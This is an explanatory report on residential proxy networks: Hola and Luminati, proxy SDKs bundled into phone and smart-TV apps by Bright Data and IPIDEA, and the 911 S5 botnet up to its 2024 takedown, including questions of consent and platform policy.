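Hola, an Israeli company, gave its users a free VPN instead of money. In return, their devices relayed other people's traffic, and Hola sold businesses access to the same devices under another brand, Luminati. Many users learned about the sales only in May 2015, after someone used Luminati to attack a message board.

### A VPN that ran on its users' devices

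An ordinary VPN company needs servers in the countries it offers and pays for the traffic through them. Hola estimated that such services typically charged about $10 a month. It avoided most of the server and traffic costs by routing each user's requests through other users' devices. A Canadian who wanted the American version of Netflix could reach it through an American user's device, while the Canadian's computer relayed traffic for someone else.

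According to its FAQ, Hola used a device only when the device was plugged in, online and idle, and the average device relayed less data per day than a 20-second YouTube clip. *Technical Analysis of Hola* (2015), by the security company Vectra AI, reports that every user who didn't pay served as an exit node. These users' devices could also store copies of web content for other users. Users could avoid this by paying $5 a month, or $45 a year, for Hola Premium.

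Frederick Brennan, who ran the message board 8chan, said that Hola began selling access to users' connections in late 2014, according to NDTV's *Popular Free VPN Service Hola Selling Users' Bandwidth for Botnets*. The Register's *'Free' VPN Hola is LITERALLY flogging access to users' devices* (2015) reports that Luminati's website claimed 9,761,015 exit nodes and that Brennan put the price at $20 per gigabyte. 404 Tech Support's *Uninstall Hola ASAP* (2015) gives a range of $1.45 to $20. Hola claimed 46 million users, about 7 million of them on Chrome, according to Hackett's *You joined a botnet if you use this VPN service* (2015). Hola could have had far more users than exit nodes because some of the 46 million may have stopped using it, and a device that was switched off couldn't relay anything.

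Financially, users got a decent deal. If a 20-second clip is about 10 megabytes, the average device relayed at most 0.3 gigabytes a month. Luminati could have sold that for 44 cents to $6, though some of the traffic came from other free users and earned nothing. At Honeygain's current rate of ten cents a gigabyte, the device's owner would earn three cents for it. Hola's users got a VPN that would otherwise have cost them $5 to $10.

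### The attack on 8chan

In late May 2015, thousands of requests to publish posts reached 8chan within 30 seconds. Brennan said this was 100 times the site's peak traffic, according to Tripwire's *Attacker Used Hola Free VPN as Denial of Service Botnet*. The requests looked legitimate and came through Luminati's exit nodes.

Brennan published his account on 26 May. He named the attacker as a spammer called "Bui" and explained that Luminati's exit nodes were Hola's users. Few people could have known this, because Hackett reports that neither company's website mentioned the other until the following day.

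Brennan was the victim, not a neutral witness, but Hola's chief executive and co-founder, Ofer Vilenski, confirmed his main point. Vilenski told The Register that the attacker had passed Hola's screening of Luminati customers. The man had posed as a corporation, according to Splinter's *VPN Hola and advocacy group Adios are fighting over privacy protocols*, and Hola closed his account. Hola disputed Brennan's claim that users could not opt out, because Premium subscribers could.

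### "Adios, Hola"

On 29 May, nine security researchers published their own findings on a website called "Adios, Hola" and urged people to uninstall the software. Motherboard's *Your Tool to Watch Netflix Abroad Also Makes You Vulnerable to Hacking* describes two of the main flaws. Hola gave each user permanent identifying numbers that any website could read and use for tracking. Some versions also let a malicious web page run programs on the visitor's computer. To demonstrate this harmlessly, the researchers made a button that opened the calculator.

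Their advisory, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Hola VPN Vulnerabilities Still Unfixed*, adds that any exit node could interfere with the traffic passing through it. Premium subscribers had paid to keep other users' traffic off their devices, but they were also at risk because their own traffic still went through exit nodes.

The researchers also posed as Luminati customers and asked a sales representative how the company enforced its ban on illegal use. "We have no idea what you are doing on our platform," he replied. Vilenski, however, told Motherboard that the company knew who its customers were and what they were doing. Both statements could be true if Hola kept records of its customers' traffic but didn't routinely look at them. Such records might help the police investigate a crime but wouldn't do much to prevent it.

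Vectra's analysis, published on 1 June, found that Hola added its own code-signing certificate to Windows' list of trusted publishers, which allowed the company to install further software without warning the user. The program that relayed traffic also contained a command console, which stayed active when the user wasn't using Hola. Someone who gained access to the console could shut down programs that were running, download files without an antivirus check and run them. They could therefore have used Hola's software to make a user's computer do more than relay traffic. Vectra didn't report that anybody had done this.

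Vectra also found five malware samples containing Hola's protocol. Two days later it clarified that the samples showed attempts to misuse Hola, that there was no evidence any had succeeded, and that Hola had enabled a botnet but wasn't one itself. It also withdrew its advice to uninstall the software, according to Digital Trends (2015). In TorrentFreak's *Hola VPN Already Exploited By Bad Guys, Security Firm Says* (2015), Hola says Vectra compared the samples to proof that burglars had tried to copy a house key, not that they had entered the house. The corrections weaken the claim of past attacks, but Vectra kept its description of the console and the certificate.

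Hola said there were two vulnerabilities and that it had fixed both within hours. The researchers counted six and accused Hola of merely breaking their test page. One of them, Sven Slootweg, said in Motherboard's *Hola Claims to Have Fixed Holes But Security Researchers Disagree* that Hola had fixed some bugs but not the most critical ones. 404 Tech Support found that the update had ended the tracking. Hola later told TorrentFreak that it had also fixed the console.

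### Whether users had agreed

Hola's main defence was that it had disclosed the exchange. Its old FAQ said the service worked "by sharing the idle resources of its users for the benefit of all". When a reporter asked about the sales, Vilenski pointed to another line in the FAQ inviting anyone interested in commercial use to write for a quote. Vectra AI also noted that Hola's website and licence openly stated that users carried each other's traffic, but it published its analysis after Hola had rewritten parts of the site.

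Critics argued that this wasn't enough to make people's consent meaningful. Brennan called the old FAQ "very vague". Techaeris' *Hola Chrome Extension Used To Sell Users Bandwidth* (2015) quotes a commenter who thought no ordinary person would read Hola's FAQ before or after installing the extension. Even a careful reader would have learned about sharing with other users without learning that Hola sold their connections to businesses. If Brennan was right about when the sales began, people who installed Hola before late 2014 couldn't have agreed to them at the time.

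Vilenski conceded that not every user knew about the peer-to-peer network, but said this was because most of them didn't care as long as the service worked. In a blog post on 1 June, Hola said it had assumed that the words "peer-to-peer" made the exchange clear, as they had for Skype, and admitted that they hadn't for everyone. The comparison with Skype is weak, because a Skype user's computer might help to carry somebody else's call, whereas a Hola user's home IP address appeared in the records of the websites Luminati's customers visited, including 8chan.

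The angry reaction shows that some users hadn't known, and most users probably hadn't, given how little the old FAQ said. But neither side offered a survey, so the proportion is unknown. Vilenski's claim that users didn't care may also be partly right. *Legal remedies* (Velmont, 2025), a comment by a former Hola worker on the Linux news site LWN, explains how the company made its money and concludes that it obtained the connections legally, since its terms mentioned the exchange. Another reader replied that he found Hola incredibly useful and loved it. One reader of a technical news site isn't a typical user, but his reply shows that a person can understand the bargain and still want it.

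Hola also argued that anyone who objected to being an exit node could pay $5 a month for Premium. But users who thought Hola was simply free had no reason to pay, because they didn't know there was anything to object to.

The two sides also disagreed about the risk to users. Vilenski said he had never heard of a user getting into trouble over relayed traffic. That is weak evidence, because a user who didn't know about the relaying wouldn't have known to blame Hola. Slootweg objected that Vilenski hadn't explained what could happen to an exit node's owner, such as arrest for something a stranger did.

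Hola later made the exchange clearer by naming Luminati in its FAQ and putting a notice at the top of its homepage. Luminati changed its description of itself from "the world's largest anonymity network" to a "VPN network". Hola also says it appointed a chief security officer, hired one of the big four auditing firms to check its security and had a compliance officer vet Luminati's customers.

### After the scandal

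The Chrome extension seemed to have disappeared from Google's store by 30 May, but Techaeris noted that installed copies should still work. Google also removed the Android app, according to Splinter. Both later returned. According to Gray's *Hola VPN Review 2026*, attackers took over the extension for several hours in 2018 to redirect visitors to a cryptocurrency wallet site. Google later removed the extension as malware, a label Hola disputed, and then let it return.

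The private equity firm EMK Capital bought a majority stake in Hola's subsidiary Luminati in 2017, and Luminati renamed itself Bright Data in 2021. Bright Data still sells access to Hola's network, and it now also recruits devices through code that other developers put in their apps. Hola still offers a free VPN in exchange for the use of people's connections, but on fewer kinds of device. Gray reports that the free Windows app and Android versions from outside Google Play can turn a device into an exit node. According to Hola, its browser extensions, iPhone app and Google Play app don't.

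Hola now says a computer relays less than 100 megabytes a day, a limit well above the size of a 20-second clip. A computer at that limit would relay 3 gigabytes a month, worth $7.50 to $24 at Bright Data's list prices. Hola Premium costs $3 to $15 a month, depending on the length of the subscription.

Sophos' *You do surprise me.exe* describes a cryptocurrency miner that arrived with Hola's browser on some users' computers in 2026. When it ran with administrator rights, it installed itself as a service that started automatically and worked while the computer was idle. Hola's chief executive, Avi Raz Cohen, blamed a compromise of the company's software supply chain. He said it had affected 0.1% of users and that Hola had rebuilt its update system. Hola hadn't meant to distribute the miner, but somebody had used its software delivery to make household computers run computations as well as relay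 traffic.

### Whether exposure shrank the pool

The public figures can't settle how many people left Hola after 2015, because they count different things.

| Date | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 46 million users | Hola's website |
| May 2015 | 7 million Chrome users | Hackett |
| August 2022 | 251 million members | Hola's homepage |
| January 2025 | Over 295 million users | Hola |
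| 2025 | 5 million users of the Chrome extension | Chrome Web Store |
| 2026 | More than 260 million downloads | Gray |

The 2022 figure survives in a copy of Hola's homepage saved by OONI, a project that measures internet censorship. That figure and the total in Hola (2025) both suggest very fast growth, but Hola may be counting everyone who has ever used the service, a number that can't fall when people leave. The total in Hola (2025) is larger than the number of downloads Gray reports a year later.

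The Chrome extension's user count fell from about 7 million to 5 million. Some users may have left because of the scandal, but the extension's later removal could also explain the drop. The drop is also weak evidence about the pool today, because Hola now describes the Chrome extension as "not a peer to peer application".

Luminati's pool seems to have grown, from the 9.76 million exit nodes it claimed in 2015 to 37 million addresses in Cloudwards' *Hola VPN*. But the newer figure is undated and comes from a review site, and an operator's address count can rise without any new devices. The pool could also have grown even if Hola's users left, since Luminati could replace them with devices from other apps.

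Exposure didn't end the business, and there is no good evidence that it made the pool of exit nodes much smaller. App stores may have had more effect than bad publicity. Hola says its extensions and its apps in Apple's and Google's stores no longer supply exit nodes. Its Windows app, which people can download directly from Hola, still does.

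## Proxy code bundled into free phone, desktop and television apps

Bright Data, which began as the business that sold Hola users' connections, also recruits devices by paying other developers to include its code in their games, screensavers and utilities. Several competitors do the same.

### How developers earn money from proxy code

Developers of free apps usually earn their money from ads, and a proxy SDK gives them another source of income. The proxy network's operator supplies the code, the developer adds it to a new version of the app, and the app store delivers that version to new and existing users. When the code first runs, it is supposed to ask the device's owner for permission. If the owner agrees, the device connects to the operator's gateways and starts relaying traffic.

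*Your Phone is My Proxy* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2021), the first study of this trade on phones, reports the prices. Four operators offered SDKs to Android developers: Luminati (now Bright Data), Oxylabs, MonkeySocks and IPninja. In June 2019 they paid $300 a month for every 10,000 active users, and by September they paid $500, or five cents per user. An app with a million active users could therefore earn $50,000 a month, whereas one company that bought data about app users offered at most $6,600.

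Proxy code also earns money when nobody is looking at the app, whereas an advertisement needs a viewer. Advertisements would also spoil a clock or virtual fish tank that someone leaves on the television all evening. *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies* (Sutter, 2026) reports proxy code in both kinds of app.

The operator gets its exit nodes cheaply. At Honeygain's current payout of ten cents a gigabyte, five cents would buy only half a gigabyte of traffic. When Mi and colleagues ran apps containing Oxylabs' SDK on simulated phones hosted on their own servers, each app relayed about a gigabyte a day. A real phone would probably relay less, but the operator would still pay less than Honeygain's rate if the phone relayed more than half a gigabyte a month.

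IPIDEA usually paid developers per download, which rewards them for getting the app onto many devices even if most owners soon delete it. Paying per active user gives developers a reason to keep people using the app.

Developers know that the code is in their app, but they have little or no control over how much traffic it relays. The operator sets the limits and can change them from its own servers. Proxy customers don't know whose device they are using. Device owners know only what they read on the permission screen, if the app showed one.

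### Proxy code on Android phones

To find apps with proxy code, Mi and colleagues searched security databases for programs that contained or contacted the domain names of the operators' gateways. From these programs they extracted 51 signatures, such as names and addresses that appear only in a particular SDK, and scanned two million Android app files for them. They found proxy code in versions of 963 apps. They inspected 100 of the flagged files by hand and ran 50 of the apps, and found no false alarms. But the scan would have missed any SDK for which they had no signature.

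In the autumn of 2019, Google Play still listed 171 of these apps, which together had about 309 million installations. The number of exit nodes was probably much lower, because the total includes people who installed a version without proxy code. One game with 100 million installations had contained Luminati's code in only six of its 21 versions, and the last of those six was from May 2018. The number of apps doesn't reveal a network's size either. MonkeySocks' code was in 715 apps and Luminati's was in 204, but the MonkeySocks apps still on Google Play had fewer than 6 million installations, compared with 229 million for Luminati's.

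All four SDKs displayed a permission request, but the wording was unclear. Luminati's screen described the app as free "in exchange for safely using some of your device's resources". The researchers showed each of 50 people one of the four operators' screens and asked what it meant. 10% thought the app might relay traffic through their phone, while 56% thought it did nothing unusual. After the researchers explained what a proxy was, 72% called the screen "not at all clear".

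The sample was small, at 50 people, and operators have since rewritten their screens, but a result of five in 50 would be very unlikely if most users had understood the old ones. Of the participants, 34% said they wouldn't relay traffic for any reward. Most of the others would allow less than an hour a day on Wi-Fi and no use of their mobile data.

The SDKs didn't offer owners those choices. They relayed less when the battery was low or the phone was on a mobile network, but three of them still used 15 to 30 megabytes of mobile data a day. They also scheduled tasks that would restart them if Android shut them down.

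While testing an app that contained MonkeySocks' code, the researchers found a fifth SDK, from an unknown operator, that never asked for permission and relayed about a gigabyte a day. The same SDK was in 21 apps that also contained Luminati's code, so an owner who agreed to join Luminati's network could also be added to the unknown operator's network without being asked.

### Bright Data's SDK on televisions

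A television makes a better exit node than a phone. It is always plugged in, stays on the home Wi-Fi, and can keep relaying traffic in standby. Most households have no data limit low enough for them to notice the traffic. People also rarely check what a television is running, because they don't think of it as a computer. It has no battery to drain or list of background apps to make them suspicious.

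*The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node in the AIScraping Economy* (buchodi, 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of Bright Data's SDK. The pseudonymous researcher buchodi, of the security firm Include Security, studied the SDK and queried Bright Data's servers, where anyone can look up the SDK's settings and a list of partner companies. The partners include Play.Works, which makes television games, and the owner of the Viber messaging app.

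A default setting allows the SDK to use up to 200 gigabytes of Wi-Fi data a month, though a typical television may relay far less. The limit equals 6.7 gigabytes a day, about as much as PacketStream's busy American exit nodes relayed in the Huang study.

Petflix, a Roku app with Bright Data's SDK, told viewers that the company would "occasionally" use their device, which is hard to reconcile with a 200-gigabyte limit. Its permission screen was otherwise better than Luminati's old one, because it named Bright Data and said that the company would use the viewer's IP address to download public web data. According to buchodi, the screen still didn't make clear that a paying customer would send scraping traffic through the viewer's home internet connection.

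In August 2026, the Norwegian security company Mnemonic showed how the code can stay inactive until someone switches it on remotely. Its researchers gained full control of a Samsung television and examined a Pac-Man game that Samsung had recommended under "Editor's Choice". The game came from Play.Works and contained Bright Data's SDK, but installing the game didn't make the television an exit node. Each time a Play.Works game starts, it contacts the company's server, and a setting there determines whether the SDK runs.

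The SDK was off for Pac-Man but on for a football-themed puzzle game, which then showed a permission screen. Once a user accepted, the SDK started a background service that kept running after they left the game. A few weeks earlier, Sutter had seen a Pac-Man app on Samsung televisions offering viewers a choice between advertisements and Bright Data. If it was the same app, somebody had since switched the SDK off.

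Play.Works claims that its games are in more than 400 million homes, and Mnemonic warns that a server-side change could activate that many exit nodes. This overstates the immediate danger, because someone in each home would still have to accept the permission screen. Bright Data's actual network is much smaller. Spur, the security company where Sutter works, estimates that it had about 9.5 million exit nodes worldwide in July 2026. Bright Data's advertised figure of more than 400 million is a count of IP addresses.

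Spur also unpacked 6,038 apps for LG and Samsung televisions, searched the files for known proxy SDKs and found them in 2,058. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), more than 42% of LG's apps and more than a quarter of Samsung's contained proxy SDKs, and most of those apps had Bright Data's.

These are shares of the apps in the stores, and the share of televisions that relay traffic could be much lower. Publishers using Bright Data's name had released 367 of the apps. Sutter suspects that many of these were simple games and screensavers made mainly to carry the SDK. If so, some may have had few users.

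PPC Land, a marketing news site, explains that an owner has to opt out or delete the app to stop the device from relaying traffic. Closing the app isn't enough. The Hacker News (2026) suggests using the home router to block the domain names that the SDK contacts. The block works even if the owner doesn't know which app contains the code, but only until the operator changes the domain names.

### Bright Data's defence

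Bright Data told KrebsOnSecurity that everyone in its network opts in through a dedicated screen and gets something in return. It said it vets every customer and that its practices have passed through a second independent audit, by the accounting firm PwC.

Mnemonic logged the destinations of traffic leaving one of Bright Data's exit nodes and found mostly visits to LinkedIn and online shops, which fits the company's account of what its customers do. However, the researchers could see only the names of the websites and only a tiny share of the network's traffic.

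The SDK also has a built-in list of private addresses that it blocks, which should keep customers away from other devices in the home. Sutter found no comparable list in samples of the SDKs from Massive and from Honeygain and Oxylabs. Oxylabs replied that it blocks requests to private addresses on its servers and in the SDK, and that updates can take time to reach televisions.

PwC's audit is weaker evidence that viewers understand what they have accepted. An auditor can confirm that a permission screen appears before relaying starts without learning whether the person who pressed "accept" knew what a residential proxy was. Roettgers reports in *Your smart TV may be scraping the web for AI* that Bright Data's product chief told streaming companies that the SDK works "silently in the background" and that users don't see or feel anything. That appeals to publishers who don't want to annoy viewers,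 but it also makes the arrangement easy for viewers to forget.

### IPIDEA's four SDKs

IPIDEA ran the same kind of business with much less disclosure. It offered developers four SDKs (Castar, Earn, Hex and Packet) for Android, Windows, iPhones and LG's webOS televisions, according to The Hacker News. A developer who switched from one SDK to another would still have been supplying devices to IPIDEA.

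According to SecurityWeek, Google's investigators found that many of the malicious apps they analysed "did not disclose that they enrolled devices". IPIDEA's operators also controlled free VPN apps that contained the Hex or Packet SDK. These apps did work as VPNs, so users had little reason to suspect that their devices were also relaying strangers' traffic.

Google counted about 600 Android apps that contained code connecting to IPIDEA's Tier One servers. On Windows, it counted 3,075 distinct program files that had contacted one of those servers, and several of them could be versions of the same program. The two counts measure different things, and neither measures how many devices were affected.

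Some of the Windows files posed as Windows Update or OneDriveSync, a name that suggests Microsoft's file-storage service. The Hacker News notes that IPIDEA's operators hadn't distributed the disguised Windows programs directly. Whoever did may have wanted the per-download payments, which give dishonest distributors a reason to hide the code. IPIDEA told *The Wall Street Journal* that it had used "relatively aggressive market expansion strategies" and had promoted itself on hacker forums, but that it opposed illegal conduct. Because it advertised on those forums, IPIDEA had reason to expect that some of its partners would find devices dishonestly.

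Bright Data and IPIDEA used much the same technique, so the case for treating them differently depends on whether device owners had agreed to it and how each company checked its customers.

### Who can agree for a household

Whoever is holding the remote can accept Bright Data's permission screen, but everyone in the home shares the connection. If a website blocks the household's IP address because of relayed traffic, people who never saw the screen lose access too. The screen typically appears only once, and according to all three examples Sutter reproduces, the proxy can keep running after the app is closed. Someone who moves in a year later may therefore share a connection that a former housemate enrolled.

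The problem is worse when the user is a child. The football game that Mnemonic tested was rated "G", which normally means suitable for all ages, and Mnemonic points out that a child might press "accept" just to get back to playing. The Pac-Man app that Sutter saw offered advertisements as the alternative, which gives a child an obvious reason to choose the proxy. A child can't weigh the risk that an investigator will question the family about a stranger's traffic. Nobody knows how often this happens, and according to PPC Land, neither Samsung nor LG has published how many households accepted the screens.

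An app can also acquire proxy code long after the owner chose and installed it. If the SDK then requests permission, the owner can refuse, but may see more advertisements as a result. The unknown SDK in the Android study didn't request permission.

An app's owner or proxy supplier can also change. Mi and colleagues confirmed that Proxyrack had bought apps from other developers and turned the devices running them into exit nodes. People who had trusted the original developer may not have noticed the sale. Another app they studied replaced IPninja's SDK with Luminati's. Users who had accepted IPninja's terms hadn't agreed to Luminati's, so the app needed to ask their permission again. Mi and colleagues don't report whether it did.

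Regular reminders and an easy way to opt out would help in all these cases, and Sutter wants platforms to require better controls. Massive, however, says controls can also cause trouble. It used to let people choose how much of their device's resources to share, but some chose so much that they overloaded their devices and blamed the product, so it now offers only an on-off switch. This is a reasonable argument against letting people set the amount, but it doesn't apply to reminders that sharing is on.

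### What the platforms allow

Since 2019, Google has allowed Google Play apps to provide proxy services to third parties only if this is the app's "primary, user-facing core purpose". The rule permits an app that openly offers to share bandwidth, but not a puzzle game that does it in the background. The table shows the main platforms' policies.

| Platform | Position on proxy code in apps |
|---|---|
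| Google Play | Allowed only if proxying is the app's main and visible purpose |
| Amazon | Prohibits apps that provide proxy services to third parties |
| Roku | Reportedly bars Bright Data's SDK and similar services |
| LG | Said in July 2026 that it would suspend apps that keep the proxy option |
| Samsung | Said in August 2026 that it had restricted new apps with proxy code, was removing existing ones and was introducing an explicit ban |
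| Apple | No specific restriction reported |

Apple's position is the least clear. A February 2026 report summarised by Slashdot lists Google, Amazon and Roku as having restricted or banned background proxy SDKs, but not Apple. Apple may still prohibit them under a more general rule. Its policy matters because IPIDEA offered its SDKs to iPhone developers, and Mnemonic describes Bright Data's iPhone code as the main subject of Include Security's research.

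LG and Samsung acted only after researchers published their findings. In February, LG still said only that Bright Data's SDK was "not officially supported" on its televisions, according to Slashdot. By then Bright Data had put more than 200 of its own apps in LG's store. Samsung hasn't said when it will finish its removals.

The older bans seem to have had an effect. The Hacker News reports that Bright Data stopped supporting Google's, Amazon's and Roku's television platforms after they restricted proxy SDKs. Of the 963 Android apps in the 2021 study, 86.6% had left Google Play by October 2019, a few months after its rule took effect. Some of those apps probably disappeared for other reasons, and the study had no comparison group. However, only ten of the 129 remaining apps still contained a proxy SDK in mid-November, which suggests developers were also removing the code. Roku's ban was less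 thorough, since some apps with the SDK stayed in its store until a journalist asked about them.

Mnemonic concludes that a ban on proxy code would be hard to enforce because an app can load most of its code from the internet. The Pac-Man package in Samsung's store was little more than 20 lines of HTML that fetched the game from Play.Works' server. A developer could pass Samsung's review with a harmless game and later replace it on the server.

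Store reviewers can look for proxy code, though. Spur found its 2,058 apps by searching the packages that the stores distribute. The Pac-Man package also had to declare the background service that would keep the proxy running after the player left the game, and a reviewer could question why a game needs that service.

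## The 911 S5 network, from free VPNs to the 2024 takedown

911 S5, a residential proxy service that ran from 2014 to July 2022, recruited users through free VPNs, as Hola did. Hola told its users, if only vaguely, that their devices would carry other people's traffic, but US prosecutors say 911 S5's software secretly installed a backdoor, a hidden way to control a computer remotely.

The fullest account of the network is *United States of America v. Yunhe Wang* (2023), the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of its alleged operator, a Chinese national. A Texas grand jury issued it on 10 May 2023, and it stayed secret until Wang's arrest a year later. No court has tried the case, so the prosecutors' claims about Wang remain allegations.

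### How computers joined the network

Prosecutors allege that Wang and others began developing the software as early as 2011, three years before the proxy service opened. They name four programs (ProxyGate, MaskVPN, DewVPN and ShineVPN), and the property they want Wang to forfeit includes web domains for a fifth, PaladinVPN.

The VPNs worked, so people who installed them had little reason to investigate them. The software also got past the computer's virus protection and installed the backdoor. Malware of this kind relaunches when the computer starts or the user logs in, so restarting the machine doesn't remove it.

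Other owners got the malware without choosing a VPN. Wang allegedly spread it through torrents, which let people download large files from one another's computers, and through "pay-per-install" services. In these schemes, a developer pays a middleman for a set number of installations in a chosen country or region. The middleman gives the developer's file to affiliates, who hide it inside other downloads and earn money once enough people have installed it. The downloads that carried Wang's malware included pirated commercial software.

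911 S5 claimed that its network consisted entirely of volunteers. On 18 July 2022, KrebsOnSecurity reported that the service had long bought installations through pay-per-install schemes, some of which it ran itself. Someone who downloads a pirated program with proxyware hidden inside hasn't volunteered. People who deliberately installed MaskVPN had agreed to the VPN, but not to the backdoor.

To keep the malware hidden, Wang allegedly hired a "crypter" around 2019, someone who encrypts malware so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. Those programs still caught ProxyGate too often, so from about 2020 he concentrated on MaskVPN and DewVPN. Prosecutors also accuse him of using "coercive measures" to make companies whitelist his software (treat it as safe), but they don't say what these were.

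### Servers, customers and revenue

According to the indictment, Wang ran the network from about 150 servers and rented about 76 of them from American companies. The servers sent commands to the infected computers, ran the service's website and gave customers access to the exit nodes. Customers could choose an IP address by country, state, city, ZIP code or internet provider. They paid for each connection, in cryptocurrency or through certain card processors.

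Prosecutors say MaskVPN infected a Lenovo laptop belonging to a resident of Frisco, Texas, on 16 March 2021. They say a customer who had paid 911 S5 in Bitcoin that January connected through the laptop five times in April, without the owner's knowledge.

Prosecutors say the backdoor let Wang's servers send programs and commands to the infected computers, and they define a backdoor as something that allows others to run code. He apparently could have used the computers to run computing jobs as well as to relay traffic. But the charges accuse him only of selling the use of their internet connections, and contain no sign that he ran computing jobs on them.

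Between 2018 and July 2022, Wang allegedly received more than $99 million from customers, or roughly $22 million a year. This figure, from the indictment, is revenue before the cost of servers and installations, though a Commerce Department official later described it as "nearly $100 million in profits". The service offered at least 200,000 addresses at any time, so each brought in at most about $9 a month on average. The owners of 911 S5's exit nodes got a free VPN or nothing, whereas a typical Honeygain user earns about $6 a month for sharing a connection.

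Prosecutors also allege that Wang knew his customers were using the service for crime, and that he aimed his malware at wealthy countries because IP addresses there were worth more to those customers.

### 19 million addresses, far fewer computers

Prosecutors allege that Wang infected millions of Windows computers, which had more than 19 million IP addresses between them over the life of the network. Al Jazeera's *Chinese man arrested for allegedly running ‘largest ever’ malware network* misreports this as "19 million infected computers".

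Officials helped cause the confusion by describing IP addresses as infected, when malware infects computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* announced the takedown under a subheading about a botnet that had "infected over 19M IP addresses". The Record's *Botnet down and administrator arrested in 911 S5 case, FBI says* repeats the phrase. The table shows what each published figure counts.

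| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 19 million | IP addresses worldwide, over the life of the network |
| 613,841 | IP addresses in the United States |
| At least 200,000 | IP addresses on offer to customers at any one time |
| "Millions" | Infected Windows computers worldwide |
| 346 | Known infected computers in the Eastern District of Texas, April 2020 to July 2022 |

Nobody has published a more exact number of computers. Applying the formula from Böck and colleagues to invented inputs shows how much the number depends on the missing details. If the average computer stayed in the network for a year and its address changed every two months, it would have had seven addresses, and 19 million addresses would represent about 2.7 million computers. If its address changed every four months, the total would be about 4.8 million. Both results fit the prosecutors' "millions".

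Customers could choose from 200,000 addresses at a time, about 1% of the total. KrebsOnSecurity similarly reports hundreds of thousands of computers a day. If the number on offer stayed at 200,000, the service would have replaced all of them about once a month for eight years. Computers changing address, computers leaving the network and the rotation of stock that prosecutors describe could all have contributed to this turnover, so the totals don't show how long a typical computer stayed.

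Surprisingly, only about 3% of the addresses were in the United States, even though Wang allegedly targeted wealthy countries and KrebsOnSecurity describes the computers on sale as predominantly American. One possible explanation is that addresses changed more often in other countries, which would have raised those countries' address totals without adding any computers. Another is that American computers spent more time on offer because customers wanted them.

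Some people carried infected laptops between home and work, so 911 S5's supposedly residential pool sometimes included company networks.

### The fraud estimate

The most serious harm attributed to 911 S5's customers is fraud against American COVID-19 relief programmes. Prosecutors estimate that 560,529 claims came from IP addresses in the network, with related losses of $5,919,590,219, or about $10,560 per claim.

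The government seems to have reached this figure by comparing the IP addresses behind suspect claims with those that 911 S5 had sold, then adding up the losses on the claims that matched. The method makes sense because someone abroad who wanted American unemployment benefits would need to appear to be in the right state. But the result depends on how carefully investigators matched the dates. An address that belonged to an infected computer in March could have belonged to another household by June, and a claim from that household would have nothing to do with 911 S5. The public documents don't explain how investigators dealt with this.

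The indictment and the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement also differ on how certain the losses are. The indictment describes an estimate made while evaluating "suspected loss due to fraud". A year later, the announcement called nearly the same number of claims fraudulent and the $5.9 billion a "confirmed" loss. Investigators may have verified the claims in the meantime, but the announcement doesn't describe how.

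Even if every claim was fraudulent and came through 911 S5, the service may not have caused the whole loss, because some of the fraudsters would probably have rented another proxy without it. The figure is better evidence of how heavily fraudsters used the network than of how much money would have been saved if it hadn't existed.

The estimate also leaves out more than 47,000 disaster loan applications that the government linked to the network's addresses, and millions of dollars in further losses that banks reported. Other customers allegedly used the service for stalking, bomb threats and child exploitation, harms that can't sensibly be measured in dollars.

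A much smaller fraud first drew investigators' attention to 911 S5. Criminals in Ghana and the United States used its IP addresses to place about 2,525 orders with stolen credit cards at ShopMyExchange, an online shop run for the US Army and Air Force. The orders were worth $5.5 million. The household IP addresses helped the criminals get past some checks, but card-fraud systems and federal investigators stopped most of the orders, and the loss was about $254,000.

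### The closure in July 2022

911 S5 closed on 28 July 2022, ten days after KrebsOnSecurity published its investigation. KrebsOnSecurity later wrote that the service had been "massively hacked" before it closed. The indictment gives the same closing date but doesn't mention a hack. The investigation had just exposed Wang, so he would also have had a reason to exaggerate one. The exposure and the reported hack came so close together that it's hard to know which ended the business, or whether Wang simply decided to stop.

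After the shutdown, customers could no longer buy access, but the malware stayed on people's computers. In May 2023, ten months later, prosecutors wrote that the computers "remain actively compromised" and that someone could turn them into a new proxy service at any time.

The claim that computers would stay infected "indefinitely" is too strong if it means all of them. People replace old laptops and reinstall Windows, and antivirus programs improve. Nobody has published a count of how many computers were still infected in 2023. However, owners who hadn't noticed strangers using their connection were unlikely to notice when they stopped, so the closure itself gave most people no reason to clean their computers.

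Owners were also unlikely to hear about the infection from the authorities, because the indictment warning that their computers were still infected was sealed until May 2024. Publishing it earlier might have helped some of them remove the malware, but it would also have alerted Wang that the United States was about to ask for his arrest. KrebsOnSecurity covered the network in 2022, but people who had downloaded a pirated game or a free VPN may not have seen the coverage.

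### The return as CloudRouter

Wang allegedly started again under a new name. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement describes an effort to "reconstitute" 911 S5 as a service at "Clourouter.io", apparently a misspelling of cloudrouter.io, the domain listed in the indictment. That domain was on the list of property to forfeit in May 2023, so prosecutors had connected it to Wang at least a year before they shut it down.

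It is less clear how much of the old network came back, because the department hasn't published how many computers CloudRouter offered or what share of them had belonged to 911 S5. According to the announcement, the operation against both services "closed the existing malicious backdoors", which suggests that the new service could still use computers infected for the old one. But Wang could also have bought new installations, as he allegedly had before.

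### The takedown in May 2024

Singapore police arrested Wang on 24 May 2024. Four days later, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on him, two associates and three companies he owned or controlled, which The Record identifies as Thai businesses. On 29 May, the Justice Department announced the operation, and the director of the FBI called 911 S5 "likely the world's largest botnet ever".

In the takedown, authorities in the United States, Singapore, Thailand and Germany seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers that had supported the original service and its successor. They also seized assets worth about $30 million and identified property worth another $30 million that Wang might have to forfeit. According to the South China Morning Post, an FBI official said the authorities had taken $29 million in cryptocurrency, which may be most of the seized assets. The property listed in the indictment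 includes a Ferrari, a Rolls-Royce and many flats in the Thai resort of Pattaya.

An infected computer needs instructions from the operator's servers, so once the authorities control those servers and the domains that lead to them, the operator can't reach the computer. This closes the backdoor, but the program may still be on the computer. The announcement describes the seizures and doesn't mention removing anything from victims' machines.

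Removing the malware therefore seems to have been left to the computers' owners. The department directed them to an FBI web page where they could find out whether they were victims, but they first had to hear about the case and suspect that it applied to them. That was easier for people who remembered installing MaskVPN or DewVPN than for those who got the malware from a pirated program and might never have seen either name. The authorities haven't published how many owners checked their computers or removed anything.

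### The case against Wang

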